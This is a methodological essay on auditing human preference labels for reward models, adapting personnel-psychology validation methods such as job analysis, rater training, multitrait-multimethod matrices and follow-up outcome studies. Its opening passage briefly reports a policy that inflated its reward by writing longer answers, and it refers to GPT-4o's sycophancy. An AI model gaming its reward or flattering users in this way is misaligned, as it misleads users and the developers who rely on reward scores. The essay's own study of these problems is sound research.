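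Larger projects also find that benchmark scores are of limited use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but that a higher-scoring model did not always produce a better policy. Policies trained with its smaller reward model tended to increase their reward by producing longer answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every ranking mistake equally, though some do no harm in training. Weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually predicted policy quality better, but the correlation could still be weak.

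A benchmark can therefore screen out bad reward models, but choosing among the good ones requires a trial with the actual policy. Neither step shows whether the original labels were sound, which the following practices address.

### Job analysis

Before building a test, personnel psychologists study the job. They watch and interview people who do it, list the tasks, and ask experienced workers how often each task occurs and how much it matters. Binning and Barrett described the aim as translating "broad organizational objectives into normative statements of valued behaviors and outcomes" (quoted in *validity binning barret*, 2011, an online seminar discussion of their paper).

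The weights that experts assign can change what a criterion measures. Experts gave live rifle fire a quarter of the weight in a Marine rifleman's total score. Scores on this task then correlated 0.66 with the total, more than scores on any other task, even though riflemen's scores on two attempts at it correlated only 0.45 with each other. These correlations don't show that the experts chose the right weights.

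The equivalent for preference labels is a written definition of a good response for each type of request, with examples and rough weights. OpenAI's testers had no explicit instructions about sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and writing such a definition might have exposed that gap. Rubrics are the closest current practice, but they usually guide an AI judge rather than the annotators.

A developer can estimate how much each feature affects annotators' choices, much as Revel and colleagues did for a reward model, and compare those weights with the definition. If the definition made accuracy twice as important as warmth but the annotators gave warmth more weight, that would count against the labels. The developer would then have to decide whether the annotators had misjudged or the definition was wrong.

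### Frame-of-reference training

*Frame-of-reference training* teaches raters a common standard. They discuss what each dimension of performance means, study examples of good and bad behaviour, rate practice cases and get immediate feedback. Pope (2024), in *Creating HR success*, reports the views of C. Allen Gorman, a management researcher who studies the method. Gorman believes there is robust laboratory evidence that it improves accuracy, but says that researchers know little about how organisations use it.

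Training raters made little difference when the person being rated was performing well. Gorman suggests that raters recognise good behaviour without help, and that training mainly helps them notice harmful behaviour. If the same holds for annotators, developers should spend training time on bad answers that look good, such as a fluent summary with an invented figure. Training would help less when annotators choose between two good answers.

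Many developers train annotators in some way. A fair trial of that training would randomly assign annotators to receive either the training or ordinary instructions, then ask both groups to choose the better response in pairs where the answer is known. If the trained group chose correctly 80 percent of the time and the other group 60 percent, labels collected under the ordinary instructions would look doubtful.

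Agreement alone would be a misleading measure of whether rater training worked. A trainer who likes long answers can teach everyone else to like them, which would raise agreement but make the labels worse. Borman's training against halo apparently had the opposite effect. Pluralists would add that a common frame of reference suits questions of fact better than questions of taste, where it may remove the differences they want to preserve.

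### Crossed designs with repeated items

In a crossed design, every annotator labels the same set of pairs, then labels it again after a delay. Generalizability theory can then be used to estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from the pairs, the annotators and the occasions. In crossed and partly crossed studies of managers, the ratee accounted for an estimated 20 to 50 percent of the variance in ratings.

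Preference datasets rarely have the structure needed to check whether ratings reflect real preferences. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a dataset would need items repeated across sessions, which can reveal non-attitudes; equivalent items in different words, which can reveal constructed preferences; and a random order of presentation, which can reveal annotators who pick whatever is easiest. Their own search had to rely on accidental repeats, and the deliberate three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only ten participants.

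The choice of agreement statistic depends on the rating design. Caban explains that Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who judge every item, whereas Krippendorff's alpha can handle a changing group of raters and missing labels. Caban surveyed 55 papers, mostly on evaluating AI agents, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. The papers were picked to illustrate different problems, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Caban also warns that agreement about a distorted signal is only "agreement on distortion".

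If annotators contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, the labels do not support claims about lasting differences in their values. If annotators change their choices more often when the responses swap places than when the order stays the same, position is affecting the labels. Even if random placement keeps this bias out of the reward model, the developer is paying for labels that contain less information than they appear to.

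### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a test of whether ratings distinguish the qualities they are supposed to measure. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Different measures of the same trait should agree, which is *convergent* evidence. Measures of different traits should agree less, which is *discriminant* evidence. *Enhancing Personality Assessment in the Selection Context*, for example, describes a plan to measure the same six personality traits by questionnaire, interview and asking people how they would handle situations at work.

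Suppose annotators see 200 pairs of responses and score how much more accurate, and how much warmer, one response is than the other. For an independent check of accuracy, specialists compare the factual claims with sources after someone has removed the surrounding prose. For warmth, a separate panel scores the tone and ignores the facts. The correlations, which are invented, might look like this:

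| | Annotators: accuracy | Annotators: warmth | Check: accuracy | Check: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: accuracy | 1 | | | |
| Annotators: warmth | 0.65 | 1 | | |
| Check: accuracy | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Check: warmth | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |

The convergent correlations are 0.35 for accuracy and 0.60 for warmth, so annotators judge warmth fairly well and accuracy poorly. Annotators also show a halo effect, scoring warm responses as accurate too. The two qualities correlate at 0.65 in their ratings but only 0.10 in the independent checks.

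The remaining correlations suggest that the halo effect comes from warmth influencing judgements of accuracy, and not the reverse. Annotators' accuracy scores correlate 0.45 with the independent measure of warmth, while their warmth scores correlate only 0.10 with the independent measure of accuracy. In a regression of the annotators' accuracy scores on both independent measures, warmth has a weight of 0.42 and accuracy only 0.31.

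This conclusion depends on how carefully the specialists checked facts, because careless scoring could hide a real connection between warmth and accuracy. The sample of 200 pairs also limits precision. A correlation of 0.35 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.47, so correlations of 0.65 and 0.10 in the matrix are clearly different, but 0.45 and 0.35 may not be.

In job ratings, this kind of comparison has mostly found weak support for separate dimensions. Jackson and colleagues attributed less than 3 percent of the variance to specific dimensions such as teamwork. Work on AI has made only parts of the comparison. Wen and colleagues, for example, compared raters' judgements of programs with each other and with an answer key, but for only one trait, correctness. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six dimensions of preference separately. Research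 on AI models' own preferences has the same gap. According to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), five such studies used four kinds of instrument, and nobody had compared the instruments on the same models and outcomes.

### Items that groups read differently

An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean comforting can pass every test of consistency. Test developers use a method called *differential item functioning* for a similar problem. They compare people from two groups who have the same overall score. If one group still answers a particular question differently, the question may not mean the same thing to both. Ghafouri and colleagues cite repeated survey findings of such differences between demographic and cultural groups. They recommend the method for preference data but did not test it.

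The method has to be adapted for preference labels, because annotators have no test score to match on. A developer could start with pairs in which one response is better on any reasonable reading, and compare only groups that do equally well on those. The groups would then judge pairs that force a trade-off, such as a blunt, more informative answer against a comforting, less informative one. Half of each group would choose the more "helpful" response, and the other half would apply a written definition of helpfulness.

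Suppose 70 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other choose the informative answer when the question uses the word "helpful" without defining it. If both figures are close to 60 percent when annotators have the definition, the groups had understood the word differently. The developer should then rewrite the instructions and would have reason to doubt the existing labels. If the gap stays at 25 points, the wording was not the cause, and a difference in values becomes more likely. Interviews with a few annotators could help confirm either explanation, since some may have ignored the definition.

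The groups can be demographic, but they could also be the staff of two contractors, or people who gave different answers when asked what "helpful" means. The method requires a dataset that records who made each label.

### Later outcomes

Psychologists distinguish *concurrent* studies, which compare current employees' test scores with their present performance, from *predictive* studies, which compare applicants' scores with their later performance. Neal Schmitt and colleagues (1984) reviewed studies published from 1964 to 1982 and found that the two designs gave roughly equal correlations. Correlations were lower when employers had also used the test to decide whom to hire, which narrows the spread of scores.

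Held-out labels are concurrent evidence because annotators produce them under the same conditions as the training labels. A predictive study would record each answer's reward score and later check whether the answer had helped, for instance by asking the user after a week whether a suggested repair had held. The experiment with simulated shoppers showed how far immediate and later ratings can diverge.

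Showing users only high-scoring answers would narrow the spread of reward scores in the same way. The developer therefore needs to show some users an answer chosen at random from those that passed safety checks. The Army's control group of unselected pilots served the same purpose.

A table of outcomes at each score level is easier to act on than a correlation. In an invented example from the National Research Council, a test correlates only 0.40 with job performance, but 98 percent of high scorers do at least adequate work, compared with 53 percent of low scorers. A developer could report how often users' problems stayed solved after answers with low, middling and high rewards. If the shares were the same at all three levels while the reward still predicted the labels, the labels would be missing something important to users.

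Outcomes are also flawed criteria, and many users will not reply. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, similarly point out that better predictions on a recruitment platform's private records do not prove that hiring improves. Waiting for outcomes is not always practical during training, but some independent check is. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the usual displays, which show the reward and the distance from the original model, do not show when quality has started to fall.

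### What does not carry over

Correcting a correlation for unreliability has no equivalent use in training. It can improve an estimate of how well a test works, but it doesn't change how the test ranks applicants.

A corrected figure for a reward model might likewise be useful in a report, but the policy trains on the reward model's uncorrected scores, including their errors. To reduce those errors, the developer has to change the labels, the training data or the model.

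The correction also cannot lower a correlation, only raise it or leave it unchanged, as *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* explains. It therefore makes a reward model that has learned a shared bias look even better.

### Editing one feature at a time

Developers can test what influences a rating much more easily than employers can. A developer can rewrite a response in a warmer tone, keep the facts, and collect new labels within a day, whereas an employer can't give an employee a different accent and have the same supervisor rate the same year's work again.

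A developer can examine the halo in the invented matrix with just four versions of an answer: accurate and plain, accurate and warm, wrong and plain, wrong and warm. One group of annotators sees pairs of these and chooses the better response, while another group chooses the more accurate one. If annotators judge the warm, wrong version more accurate than the plain, correct one, warmth has influenced their judgement of accuracy. If they recognise the error but still prefer the warm version, they have given accuracy less weight than the developer's definition requires. Better access to sources might solve the first problem. The second calls for clearer instructions or a decision about whose priorities should count.

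Someone still has to check the edits for unintended changes, such as a dropped caveat. Comparing two rewritten versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

### A minimal audit

Checking labels is much cheaper than running the military's hands-on tests, which few employers copied, and the validation practices can share material. A developer may still prefer to spend the money on more labels. The following design covers one type of request, such as personal advice, and assumes that the developer has already written a definition of a good answer.

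| Part of the audit | Judgements | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats: 200 ordinary pairs, 3 annotators each, on two occasions | 1,200 | The rate of self-contradiction, to within about 4 percentage points |
| Edited pairs: 3 features, 100 pairs each, 3 annotators per pair | 900 | A preference of 60 to 40 for an irrelevant feature |
| Separate scores: the 200 ordinary pairs, 3 annotators, accuracy and warmth | 1,200 | A large halo, when compared with the independent checks |
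| Different readings: 35 trade-off pairs, 2 groups, 2 wordings, 5 annotators in each combination | 700 | A gap of 15 percentage points between groups under either wording |
| **Total from annotators** | **4,000** | |
| Independent checks: the 200 ordinary pairs, accuracy and warmth | 400 | Whether annotators' scores match outside evidence |
| Follow-up: 200 users who saw high-reward answers and 200 who saw low-reward ones | 400 | A gap of 14 percentage points in later success |

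These rough figures assume a self-contradiction rate of about 30 percent and, for the gaps and preferences, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size at the usual 5 percent significance level. They also treat judgements as independent, which is not quite true. If there are 60 annotators and differences between them account for 5 percent of the variation, the margin of error on self-contradiction grows from 3.7 to 4.4 points. Recruiting more annotators helps more than asking the same ones for extra labels. The test of different readings is the least precise, since it would reliably detect the definition's effect on the gap between groups only if that effect were at least about 21 points.

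At three minutes each, 4,000 judgements would take 200 hours. Checking the facts in 200 pairs might take specialists another 100 hours, at half an hour per pair. If a quarter of users answer the follow-up question, the developer would have to ask 1,600 of them to get 400 answers.

An audit that takes as much effort as 4,000 labels is a small addition to a large dataset. HH-RLHF has 160,800 labelled pairs, so 4,000 more would enlarge it by 2.5 percent and reduce its random sampling error by only about 1.2 percent. The extra labels would not correct a bias that annotators share, but an audit could reveal it. The argument is weaker for a developer with only 5,000 labels, because the audit would nearly double the annotation bill.

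That developer should begin with the independent checks and the edited pairs. Repeating labels shows whether annotators are consistent, but only outside evidence can reveal errors they make consistently. A developer of any size should also decide before collecting the data which results would lead them to rewrite the instructions, replace some labels or stop using a reward model. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away a bad result, especially if the reward model already has a good benchmark score.
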